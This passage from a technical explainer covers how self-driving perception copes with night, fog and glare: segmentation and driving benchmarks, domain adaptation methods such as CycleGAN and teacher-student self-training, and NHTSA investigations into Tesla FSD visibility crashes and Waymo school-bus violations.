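Trucks remain a problem even after night training. Training DeepLabv3+ on all four conditions raised their IoU at night from 8.3 to 24.7, so part of the difficulty may be that the night images contained too few trucks. Because trucks are rarer than cars, a company could collect enough night images to recognise cars and still have too few to recognise trucks.

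Once a network has trained for night, fog is the harder condition for recognizing people. The IoU for people was 67.4 at night but only 53.5 in fog, where distant pedestrians are small and faint.

### Confidence in ambiguous pixels

A wrong label would do less harm if the network gave it low confidence. Segmentation networks usually end with a step called softmax, which turns the scores for each pixel into values that add up to 1. Engineers often use the largest value as a measure of confidence.

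Sakaridis and colleagues tested whether low confidence identified the pixels that annotators had marked as ambiguous. Their measure flags every pixel whose confidence is below a threshold. Flagging an ambiguous pixel raises the score, and flagging a clear one lowers it. The final score is averaged over many thresholds. A network that is 100% confident everywhere flags nothing and gets its ordinary mIoU.

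Across all four conditions, DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8 with softmax confidence and 70.0 with this constant confidence, but at night the two were nearly tied, at 59.1 and 59.2. Perfect flags would have raised the night score to 67.1, a gain of 7.9 points, compared with 1.5 in rain. A better confidence score would therefore help most at night. However, these networks had trained on the conditions in the test, so the experiment doesn't measure how overconfident a network trained only on daytime images would be at night.

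### From pixels to driving

A car can mislabel the sky and still stay in its lane, so a low mIoU doesn't show how badly the car will drive. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) reports closed-loop tests in VISTA, a simulator that uses real road recordings to generate new views as the policy steers.

Five factors define each condition: scene, season, weather, time of day and the other road users present. A typical policy is trained on rural roads on dry summer days with cars around. Testing it on the same kind of road at night changes one factor, testing it in a city at night changes two, and adding animals changes three. A run succeeds if it lasts 200 simulator steps, or just under seven seconds. A 60% success rate therefore means that four in ten drives fail within seven seconds.

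Changing day to night lowered success by 31% on average, about the same as moving from rural roads to a city. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10%, and adding rain lowered it by about 7%. The last figure may understate the effect of rain, because the only test in the paper's detailed results that adds rain alone used one of the strongest policies, which had trained in three conditions and succeeded in 93.1% of its runs.

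The choice of policy had a large effect. A convolutional neural network (CNN) combines small local patterns in an image, while a vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into patches and can relate distant ones directly. Mallak and Maalouf trained both from scratch on driving recordings. They also gave a small ViT the output of DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2, three large networks pretrained on images or on images and text. These networks were frozen, meaning that driving data didn't change them.

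| Policy | One factor changed | Two | Three | Average success (%) | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 | about 7 ms |
| ViT | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 | 17 ms |
| DINO + ViT | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 | about 40 ms |
| CLIP + ViT | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 | about 67 ms |
| BLIP-2 + ViT | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 | 2,355 ms |

Pretrained features helped far more than switching from a CNN to a ViT. The BLIP-2 policy still succeeded in 92.1% of runs when only the time of day changed. One likely reason is that large image collections include night scenes, so the pretraining covered darkness even though the driving data did not. But BLIP-2 takes more than two seconds per decision, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres. DINO's average success rate is 4.5 points lower than BLIP-2's, but it takes about 40 milliseconds per decision,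 in which the same car travels roughly half a metre.

A ViT averaged 49.2% with 16 frames as input, eight points lower than with one frame. Simply adding frames therefore didn't make the policy more robust, although extra frames might be expected to reduce noise in dark images.

### Why the effects don't add up

If darkness and a city scene each independently reduced successes by 31%, the two together would reduce them by about 52%, since 0.69 × 0.69 is 0.48. The measured drop with both was 28.6%, smaller than with either change alone. The BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 60.6% of city runs by day but 84.8% at night.

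Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights make important edges visible again. But VISTA relies on real recordings, so its day and night scenes may show different streets, and an easier bend or a wider lane could also explain the result.

Other combinations were much worse. Going from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered success by 81%. However, the spring-trained policy described in the paper was trained on only five recordings, used no pretrained features and did worse overall than similar policies trained in summer or winter. The average for night alone includes stronger policies, so part of the apparent interaction between season and darkness may come from comparing different policies.

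The paper's headline result on data has a similar problem. Its abstract reports a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the number of recordings from 5 to 14, but the 5 recordings were made in spring and the 14 in summer. The policy trained on the spring recordings averaged 45.4%, and the one trained on the summer recordings averaged 57.2%. The same type of policy reached 52.4% with 5 summer recordings, so 4.8 points of the gain came from more summer data and the other 7 came from changing the season.

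The study also reports that switching from night to day lowered success by 67.4%, which seems to conflict with the good transfer in ACDC. The paper doesn't identify the night-trained policy behind this figure, so any explanation is tentative.

One difference between the ACDC and VISTA results is how much each score could rise. ACDC's night-trained network scored 59.2 at night and 58.5 in daytime fog. The unfamiliar images probably lowered its score while their better lighting raised it. In VISTA, the single-frame CNN and ViT succeeded in every run in their training condition. If the night-trained policy did too, easier images couldn't raise its score, and the score would show the full loss from any unfamiliar ones.

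ACDC's table also doesn't test the night-trained network on clear days. The tasks differ too, because ACDC's network has to identify every part of the scene, while a driving policy only has to output controls. The policy could therefore learn to steer by the patch of road in its headlights, a cue that disappears in daylight. In a closed-loop test, the first steering error also moves the car to a position where the road looks even less familiar.

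### How much of the loss is due to light

ACDC's night images differed from the clear-day network's Cityscapes training images in city and camera as well as lighting. Wang, Yang and colleagues removed most differences other than lighting by recording the same scenes by day and night on a closed 69-acre test field at Chang'an University in China.

A person drove each route. The car then repeated it automatically by day and again at night, using lidar and a detailed map to find its position. Parked cars stayed in the same places. Software paired images taken within 5 centimetres of each other, and four people removed pairs that were misaligned or contained different moving objects. This left 9,538 pairs covering 12 arrangements of street lamps and vehicle lights.

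The team then tested how well YOLOv11, an object detector, found cars at night. A version trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, had an average precision of 0.316. Further training on daytime images from the test field lowered this to 0.166, even though those images showed the same places and parked cars as the night images.

A change in light, together with the camera settings it requires, is therefore enough to cause serious failures. But the paper doesn't report the detector's score on the matching daytime images, so how far the score drops at night is unknown.

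An image-enhancement network called SNR-Aware recovered much of the lost performance. It learned from the day-night pairs to turn a night image into its daytime version, and the day-trained detector's score rose to 0.550 on the enhanced images. This suggests the dark images still contained many of the cues the detector needed.

The result could also be too favourable. The researchers split each sequence at random into training and test images, so the enhancement network may have trained on nearly identical views of the parked cars in the test images and partly learned what belonged at each location. On nuScenes, the method raised the camera-only detector's average precision only from 0.134 to 0.148, although the team enhanced just one of the six camera views.

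Making a night image look more like daytime doesn't guarantee better detection either. Another enhancement method, Retinexformer, brought the night images much closer to their daytime counterparts by standard image-quality measures, but it lowered the COCO-trained detector's score from 0.316 to 0.173.

ACDC allows a rough estimate of how much segmentation worsens at night. An extended version of the dataset includes labels for some of the clear-day images, taken with the same camera in the same position on the car as the night images. DeepLabv2, trained on Cityscapes, scored 51.7 on the clear-day images and 30.1 at night. The places and mix of objects were not identical, so the change in light may not explain the whole loss of about 22 points.

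When DeepLabv2 was trained on ACDC's labels instead, it scored 62.5 by day and 45.4 at night. Training on night labels thus raised the night score by about 15 points but left it 17 points below the day score. Some of that gap may come from the larger number of labelled clear-day images, and some probably comes from detail the camera never captured.

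## Adapting a daytime model with unlabelled or synthetic night images

Night images are easy to record but slow to label. ACDC's annotators, for example, needed matching daytime photographs to identify what was in some dark areas. Engineers therefore try to adapt a daytime model using labelled day images and unlabelled night ones, an approach called unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA).

Developers can turn labelled day images into artificial night images and train the model on them with the original labels. They can also train it on real night images, using the daytime model's own predictions as labels. The model can also keep adapting while the car drives.

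### Turning day images into night images

CycleGAN learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. One generator network, G, turns day images into night images, and another, F, does the reverse. Two discriminator networks learn to distinguish real images from generated ones. Training rewards each generator when a discriminator classifies its output as real, so G's output comes to resemble the night collection.

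Realism alone isn't enough, because G could turn a day image into a convincing night picture of a different street, and the day labels would then be wrong. CycleGAN therefore also penalises whatever gets lost on a round trip:

cycle loss = average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

Here x is a day image, y is a night image, and the bars mean the difference in pixel values. If G deletes a cyclist, F cannot put the cyclist back in the right place, so the first term rises. When translation works, a box drawn around a car in the day image still fits that car in the night version.

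The cycle loss doesn't guarantee a usable image. G can leave a trace of the cyclist that is too faint for a detector to find but strong enough for F to reconstruct the original. G also has to generate details that the day image doesn't show, such as which windows are lit. Xu shows one generated image with a patch of green noise in the sky and warns that such artefacts can limit a detector's accuracy on real night scenes.

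Fourier domain adaptation (FDA) is a simpler method that doesn't use generators. It breaks a day image and a night image into patterns of different widths, then adjusts the strengths of the broadest patterns in the day image to match those in the night image. This changes the overall brightness and colour but leaves most edges where they were.

### How many night images a detector needs

Xu's experiment with mixtures of day and night images from BDD100K gives a rough idea of how much real and generated night images help a detector. Xu trained a small detector, YOLOv5s, on each set in the table and then trained it again with CycleGAN images included. The scores are mAP on night images at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

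| Real day images | Real night images | Night mAP | Night mAP with CycleGAN images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0 | 31.8 | 37.9 | 6.1 |
| 35,000 | 5,000 | 41.9 | 44.3 | 2.4 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 2.1 |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 44.1 | 45.4 | 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 0.2 |

The first 5,000 real night images added 10.1 points, about three quarters of the total gain from 20,000 images. Each further 5,000 added between 0.7 and 1.5 points. Xu suggests that the detector may already have learned the main features of night scenes from the first 5,000.

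Generated images alone added 6.1 points, but to make them Xu still had to train CycleGAN on 4,386 real night images and 8,284 day images, none of which needed labels. A similar number of real night images with labels added 10.1 points, so labelling was worth roughly 4 points here.

CycleGAN also helped when some labelled night images were available. With 5,000 of them, adding generated images brought the score to 44.3, about the same as using 15,000 real night images without CycleGAN. With 20,000, adding generated images made almost no difference.

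These figures come from one small detector, trained for only 20 passes through the data with one random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance. Xu also describes the augmented sets inconsistently. A formula includes only real and generated night images, while the results table lists the original mixtures of day and night. If the augmented sets were larger, some of the gain might have come from extra training rather than from the night style. A statistical comparison called an MMD test showed weaker evidence of a difference from real night images after augmentation, but this doesn't rule out extra training as a cause.

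Translation is also better suited to the shift in lighting than to rare scenarios. CycleGAN could turn a daytime recording of an overturned lorry into a night scene, but someone has to have recorded the lorry first.

### Self-training with a teacher and a student

Self-training uses real night images, so it doesn't have to invent their lighting. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, describe the simplest version:

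1. Train a model on labelled day images.
2. Freeze the model and run it on unlabelled night images. The most probable class for each pixel becomes its pseudo-label.
3. Train a new model on the day images with their true labels and the night images with their pseudo-labels.

Training a new model on the first model's pseudo-labels can work because the first model is usually right about some parts of a night image. For example, it may recognise a car under a street lamp, and training on that car can teach the new model features that also appear on cars in shadow. But the pseudo-labels never change, so the new model also learns the first model's mistakes.

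Newer methods keep updating the pseudo-labels, using two copies of the network. The student learns from the training images, while the teacher produces the pseudo-labels and changes slowly. After each training step,

θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student

where θ stands for a network's adjustable numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, set α to 0.999, so the teacher moves 0.1% of the way towards the student at each step. If the student stopped changing, the teacher would take about 700 steps to close half the gap. One bad update to the student therefore has little effect on the pseudo-labels.

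The teacher's confidence determines how much each night image counts:

q = (number of pixels whose highest class probability exceeds a threshold) / (total number of pixels)

If the teacher is confident about 60% of an image's pixels, the training software multiplies the student's loss on that image by 0.6. The uncertain pixels still contribute to the loss, whereas other methods discard them.

Class mixing makes the task harder and adds some reliable labels. The software picks some of the classes in a day image, cuts out their pixels and pastes them into a night image:

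mixed image = H × day image + (1 − H) × night image

H is 1 for the pasted pixels and 0 elsewhere. The same rule combines the true day labels with the night pseudo-labels. The student might then have to find a brightly lit cyclist on a dark street, and at least the cyclist's label is certain to be right. But pasting can put objects in impossible places, for example a car in the sky.

Masking hides patches of the night image from the student, which still has to predict the teacher's labels for the whole image. If a patch between two stretches of pavement is hidden, the student has to infer from the surroundings that it is probably pavement too. This could be particularly useful at night, when a surface's texture may be invisible.

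Englert and colleagues combine these parts into one loss:

L = L_day + q (λ₁ L_night + λ₂ L_masked) + λ₃ L_feature

The last term penalises the student when its features move too far from those of its pretrained network, which may have been trained on a much wider range of images. Engineers choose the λ values to weight each term.

Another network can help correct errors in the pseudo-labels. Kang, Mithun and colleagues (2026), in *Fieldable Low-Light Multi-Task Perception via Foundation-Model-Assisted Domain Adaptation*, used Segment Anything, a large pretrained network that outlines objects without naming them. They gave each outlined region the class that the teacher had assigned to most of its pixels. If the teacher labels 70% of a dark car as car and 30% as road, the whole region is relabelled as car. But if the teacher labels most of the car as road, the correctly labelled pixels are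 changed to road too.

Kang and colleagues adapted a model from Cityscapes to a handheld night camera using 1,000 unlabelled night frames. On 51 frames that they labelled by hand, the adapted model scored 55.3 mIoU. A self-trained model for segmentation alone scored 52.9, and a large pretrained system with no adaptation scored 43.9. The pretrained system took 34 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, compared with 0.04 seconds for the adapted model, which uses Segment Anything only during training. The test set is small, so the 2.4-point lead over the other self-trained model is uncertain. The adapted model still failed in severe glare and very dark areas.

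### How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

Self-training on a single image patch only strengthens the model's initial guess, even when that guess is wrong. Suppose the model gives a patch of black night sky a 60% probability of being a building and a 40% probability of being sky. The pseudo-label is "building", so training raises the building probability. In a simplified calculation with a large learning step and the pseudo-label updated each time, that probability rises from 60% to 69%, then 75%, then 80%. If it had started at 40%, the same process would have pushed it towards zero.

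Self-training works best where the daytime model is already mostly right, because its wrong labels have to be corrected by similar patches it labelled correctly. Suppose the model sees 100 similar patches of black sky and labels 70 correctly. Training on all 100 labels will tend to pull the other 30 towards the right answer. If it labels 70 as buildings instead, training will tend to spread the mistake. The model is often mostly wrong about night skies, since several networks trained on clear daytime images had a sky IoU close to zero in ACDC's tests.

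Confidence weighting doesn't prevent self-training from reinforcing a model's errors. If the model becomes more certain that the night sky is a building, more pixels pass the confidence threshold and the image gets a larger weight in training. Updating the teacher model slowly delays this but provides no way to detect the mistake.

Early results on ACDC are consistent with such a loop. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.0 mIoU for an unadapted DeepLabv2. Of the eight older adaptation methods that Li and colleagues list for that network, five scored lower. One self-training method, CRST, reduced the IoU for trucks from 29.8 to 3.7 and for bicycles from 35.8 to 8.6. Another, MRNet, reduced the IoU for sky from 44.2 to 5.0. These final scores show that adaptation can make a model worse,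 but not how these classes collapsed during training.

Independent evidence can break the loop. Refign uses ACDC's matched clear-day images to correct the pseudo-labels for the same places in bad conditions. If the daytime image shows sky above a roof, Refign can correct a night-time prediction of "building" there. With DAFormer's network, Refign raised sky IoU from 45.8 to 95.7 and overall mIoU from 55.3 to 65.5. A company can collect matching images by driving a route again in daylight, without labelling either drive. Moving objects won't match, though, so a daytime image can't show whether a pedestrian was there at night.

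Image enhancement can create another feedback loop. A network that brightens a dark image may add a false edge, which the segmentation network may then label as a wall. If the enhancement network uses that label as guidance, it may make the false wall clearer. In *Ultra*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by estimating whether each network's guidance helps the other before accepting it. But without night labels, their estimate for segmentation still relies on the model's confidence and pseudo-labels. Their additions raised mIoU on ACDC's validation images only from 65.0 to 65.6.

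### Progress from Cityscapes to ACDC

To test these methods, researchers usually train a model on labelled Cityscapes images from clear days and 1,600 ACDC images without their labels. They then measure its mIoU on 2,000 other ACDC images, covering night, fog, rain and snow together.

| Method | Year | Network | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | DeepLabv2 | 38.0 |
| FDA, the best method in ACDC's first tests | 2021 | DeepLabv2 | 45.7 |
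| DAFormer | 2022 | Transformer | 55.4 |
| HRDA | 2022 | Transformer with high-resolution crops | 68.0 |
| MIC | 2023 | As HRDA | 70.4 |
| ICM | 2026 | DINOv3 | 75.7 |

The score roughly doubled, but the networks improved along with the adaptation methods. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested their method, HeuSCM, on three networks, which helps separate the two effects. HeuSCM learns during training which classes to paste from day images. It scored 58.7 with DeepLabv2, 65.7 with DAFormer's network and 72.9 with HRDA's.

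Adaptation raised DeepLabv2's score by 20.7 points, from 38.0 to 58.7, and changing the network then added another 14.2. These figures only roughly separate the two effects, because the newer networks would probably have scored higher without adaptation too, and HRDA also changes how the model processes image detail. HeuSCM also builds on Refign, so some of its gain comes from the matched daytime images.

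Li and colleagues' ICM has a smaller effect than its place in the table suggests. It divides each image into 64 patches and works on background classes such as road, pavement and sky. Where the teacher's prediction for a patch has low confidence, ICM copies in pixels from a patch with the same predicted class and higher confidence. It then trains the student to make the same prediction as before. For example, ICM might paste clear sky over foggy sky, so that the student learns to classify both as sky.

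ICM scored 5.3 points higher than the published MIC result, but most of that gain came from using a newer network, DINOv3. When Li and colleagues gave MIC the same network, ICM's lead fell to between 1.3 and 2.0 points. ICM also seems to help without the newer network, since it added 1.5 points on the validation images with the older type. In a simpler set-up with three runs each, ICM raised the average from 62.6 to 64.5, and the spread between runs was about 0.6 or 0.7 points.

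By 2026, a model adapted without ACDC labels had scored slightly above the 74.8 that HRNet reached in 2021 after training with them. The 2026 network is much newer, so this comparison doesn't show that labels are unnecessary. Li and colleagues say that a noticeable gap remains between adapted models and models trained with full labels.

### Dark streets remain harder

An average over four conditions can rise without much improvement at night. Most of ICM's gains came from fog and snow, and Li and colleagues found smaller gains on ACDC's night images and on Dark Zurich, a separate set of night street scenes. They suspect that ICM helps less in severe darkness, where sky and vegetation can look almost identical.

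A possible explanation is that if the teacher mislabels a black tree as sky, ICM may paste real sky over the tree and train the student to keep labelling it as sky. Across all conditions, ICM's sky IoU was 77.4, while the 2025 method WA2Net reached 95.6 despite a lower mIoU. Sky matters little for steering, but the gap shows that a method with a higher mIoU can still be weaker on a common class.

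Scores are also much lower on Dark Zurich. HeuSCM and Ultra both reached 52.8 on its validation images, compared with 72.7 and 73.0 on ACDC's. The datasets have different streets and cameras, so darkness may not explain the whole gap. The two papers share a lead author, so their matching scores are weaker evidence than two independent results would be. A 2023 method, InforMS, had already reached 52.5 with the same network, so the reported improvement over three years was only 0.3 points.

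### When better pretraining replaces adaptation

Vision foundation models (VFMs) are large pretrained networks such as DINOv3. They made driving policies more robust to new conditions in the VISTA tests, so there may be less for adaptation to fix.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rein++*, tested this with labelled images from the video game GTA V and real street images from Cityscapes. They froze DINOv2, an existing pretrained model, and trained only a small segmentation network on its output. This combination scored 68.1 on Cityscapes, compared with 57.4 for the best older method they list for unseen domains. Training a small number of additional parameters raised the score to 71.9, still without any Cityscapes images. Adding unlabelled Cityscapes images and Segment Anything's outlines raised it to 78.2, so adaptation still added about 6 points even with a strong pretrained network.

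The benefit of adaptation can disappear if the labelled data are varied enough. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman found that adaptation added 8 points over ordinary training when the labelled data came from one synthetic source, only 2 when the synthetic data were stronger, and nothing when they used more varied real data. They also reached 85 mIoU by combining synthetic data and adaptation with one sixteenth of Cityscapes' labels (about 186 images), and a model trained on all the labels did no better.

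If the same were true at night, a company should label a few hundred varied night images before trying more elaborate adaptation. But Cityscapes contains daytime scenes, which show more detail and are easier to label than night scenes. Li and colleagues compared ICM only with another adapted DINOv3 model, so their results don't show how well DINOv3 would do on ACDC after training on daytime labels alone.

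A better pretrained network may help most in conditions that nobody adapted the model to. In *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024) combined adaptation with a larger foundation model and gained 3.1 points in the target domain and 10.3 on out-of-distribution data. The out-of-distribution gain may matter more for a car that has adapted to night and then meets snow.

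### Adapting while the car drives

All the methods so far finish training before the car sets off. In test-time adaptation, the model keeps updating as it receives new images, which could help if a dry afternoon turns into a wet night. The car has no true labels for these images, so the model usually learns from a teacher model's predictions instead.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a system called TTA-DAME in *Technical Report for ICCV VCL 2023 Challenge*. A classifier first labels each frame as day or night, counting dawn and dusk as night. Night frames go to a separate detector trained on darkened day images. For day frames, the system combines an adapting detector with two others, including one trained on the original daytime data.

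The adapting student updates once every two frames, and its teacher follows slowly. These updates can cause forgetting, so after an hour of rain the model may be worse at detecting objects in dry weather. To limit this, TTA-DAME gives every student parameter a 10% chance of returning to its original value at each update. Keeping the original detector in the group also preserves some of what the adapting one might lose.

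On simulated driving videos, a detector with ordinary teacher–student adaptation had an average precision of 47.1, and the full TTA-DAME system reached 49.4. Random resetting added 0.7 points, and sending night frames to the night detector added 0.4. The 47.1 baseline already included adaptation, so these results don't show how much adapting during the drive helped.

The day–night classifier was right for 94.5% of validation images, so about one frame in 18 would go to the wrong detector. Averaging its decisions over several seconds would remove isolated mistakes, but a long tunnel or a brightly lit street could cause errors that last much longer. The night detector might also do worse on real roads because it was trained on darkened day images rather than real night scenes.

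Routing has a practical advantage over continual updates because, if the day and night detectors stay fixed, engineers can test both before release and know which versions are on the road. A detector that updates itself every two frames may within minutes differ from the version they tested, and nobody is there to correct its pseudo-labels if they are wrong.

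## Rare situations that defeated self-driving cars on public roads

A car that drives past a stopped school bus may have failed to detect the bus, or it may have detected the bus and followed a bad rule. The repair depends on which happened, because more training images can't correct a rule. Investigators or companies have published enough about some well-known failures on public roads to tell which part was at fault, but the cause of others is still unknown.

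Much of the evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and can upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which examines the suspected defect in more depth. Opening either one doesn't mean NHTSA has found a defect. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect files a recall report. The remedy for a self-driving car is usually a software update, which may not require taking the car to a garage. If NHTSA doubts that a remedy worked, it can open a recall query.

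| Case | What failed | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust | Perception, and the software that should warn of poor visibility | NHTSA's review of crashes, still open |
| Waymo at school buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction and a planning rule | Waymo's recall report |
| Waymo at a school bus, January 2026 | Remote staff | A news aggregator |
| Waymo at school buses, other cases after the fix | Unknown | NHTSA is investigating |
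| Waymo at Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | Perception | Waymo's recall report |
| Waymo in closed Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Perception, planning or both | Waymo's report doesn't separate them |
| Waymo in closed lanes, November 2026 recall | Unknown | Waymo has described only the behaviour |
| Waymo and an officer hidden from view | Unknown | Waymo has described only the sequence |
| Waymo in a San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Planning | Waymo's recall report |
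| Waymo in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Too many requests to remote staff at once | Waymo's public explanation |
| Uber, 2018 | Perception, prediction and human supervision | A federal accident investigation |
| Cruise, 2023 | Perception of a collision, and the response to it | Cruise's recall report |

Waymo appears often partly because it runs thousands of driverless cars and files reports about them, so the table can't rank companies by safety.

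### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crash reports, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) in March 2026. NHTSA's summaries closing the first stage and opening the second, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), report nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars equipped with FSD, whether or not they have failed.

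In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either didn't detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only just before impact. NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's answers, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Without an earlier alert, a driver watching the car follow its lane smoothly might have had no sign that it couldn't detect the vehicle in front.

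NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common". The crashes therefore look more like the result of a distribution shift than long-tail events, and Tesla could have identified these conditions and tested for them in advance.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it couldn't judge whether the fix worked.

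According to NHTSA's letter, another update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which may have made the warning easier to miss. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety tests. It also asked how Tesla had reduced false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. Requiring stronger evidence before the car reacts reduces false alarms but can also delay or suppress real ones.

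Tesla said in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results. Even if the technique solves glare, it can't recover light that fog or dust scatters before it reaches the lens.

NHTSA also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the design changes and to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. NHTSA hasn't published the document's contents, and the title doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded or whether they were discussing these crashes.

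Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the 24 answers to September 23, including those on photon counting, the internal document, the individual crashes and the driver alerts. None of the answers appears to be public yet.

Tesla has argued that the size of its fleet solves the problem of rare events. One of the posts that NHTSA asked it to justify claims that its cars drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore handle "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". At that rate, the fleet covers about 206 million miles a day. In Koopman's example of heavy-tailed surprises, each kind of surprise occurs once per 100 billion miles, so Tesla's fleet would meet each kind about once every 16 months.

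A fleet can encounter a situation without its engineers learning from it. Somebody has to find the event in the recordings, work out the right response and train or test the software on it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. If Tesla can't reliably find the crashes, it will probably have even more trouble finding near misses. The crashes under investigation happened in glare, fog and dust, which the fleet must have encountered many times.

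### Passing stopped school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. A model can learn to recognise a bus from thousands of ordinary examples, but the car must behave differently when the lights are flashing or the arm is out.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. According to NHTSA, the car came from a side street on the bus's right, crossed in front of the bus and turned left around it. The car passed close to students who were getting off, then passed the stop arm on the other side of the bus.

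Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out. The cars had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The rule had caused no known problem of this kind until Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions differently. This software reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. After stopping for a school bus, a car with the new software sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the rule then made it move.

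The cars perceived the school buses well enough to stop or start stopping, but a wrong prediction and a planning rule together made them go again. A software update had changed the predictions sent to the planning software, so a rule that had worked with the old predictions failed with the new ones, even though school buses were the same as before. Road data from before the update could have revealed this only if Waymo had replayed the right scenes with the new software.

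The first event Waymo later traced to this defect happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated its cars between November 5 and November 17. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions linked to the defect. It told Axios it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

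The Austin Independent School District had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo told the district in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars didn't receive it until November 17. An incident on December 1 is stronger evidence. A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* said it showed that the changes hadn't resolved the problem.

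*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) reports six more violations, recorded by schools in Atlanta. That makes at least 25 in the two cities, about twice the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect. Some violations may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause from the one Waymo repaired.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The agency aims to identify what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal body that investigates transport accidents, is investigating separately.

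Most incidents could have come after the fix even if it made them much less frequent, because the period after it was much longer. The defect had been active for about eight weeks before the fix, whereas nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, or about 41 weeks without the summer holidays. If Waymo's cars passed ten buses a week before the fix and two a week afterwards, there would be 80 incidents before it and 82 after it, although the fix had cut the weekly rate by 80%.

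The real figures could also show no improvement. NHTSA has withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the query, so outsiders cannot compare the weekly rates. The comparison would also need the number of school buses the cars met, which changes as a fleet expands. Even on the favourable reading, cars continued to pass stopped buses after Waymo had updated its whole fleet.

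Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That suggests an improvement, but a citation requires someone to record the incident and an authority to act on it, and the period includes the summer, when few school buses run. The statement also doesn't rule out citations in the four months after the November fix.

At least one later incident reportedly had a human cause. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics. If that account is right, the November update couldn't have prevented the mistake. In many places, even a correct answer wouldn't have settled whether the car could go, because the duty to stop depends on the bus's signals and not on whether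 a child is visible.

Also in January, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury and opens an investigation. HeadTopics reports that the car was going about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and that the injuries were minor. NHTSA hasn't said whether the car detected the child late or drove too fast for a street full of children, so it isn't yet clear whether this was a perception failure or a planning failure.

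### Driving into closed freeway lanes

A closed freeway lane looks much like an open one, except perhaps for a sign on the ramp or a row of cones. Workers may be standing behind the cones.

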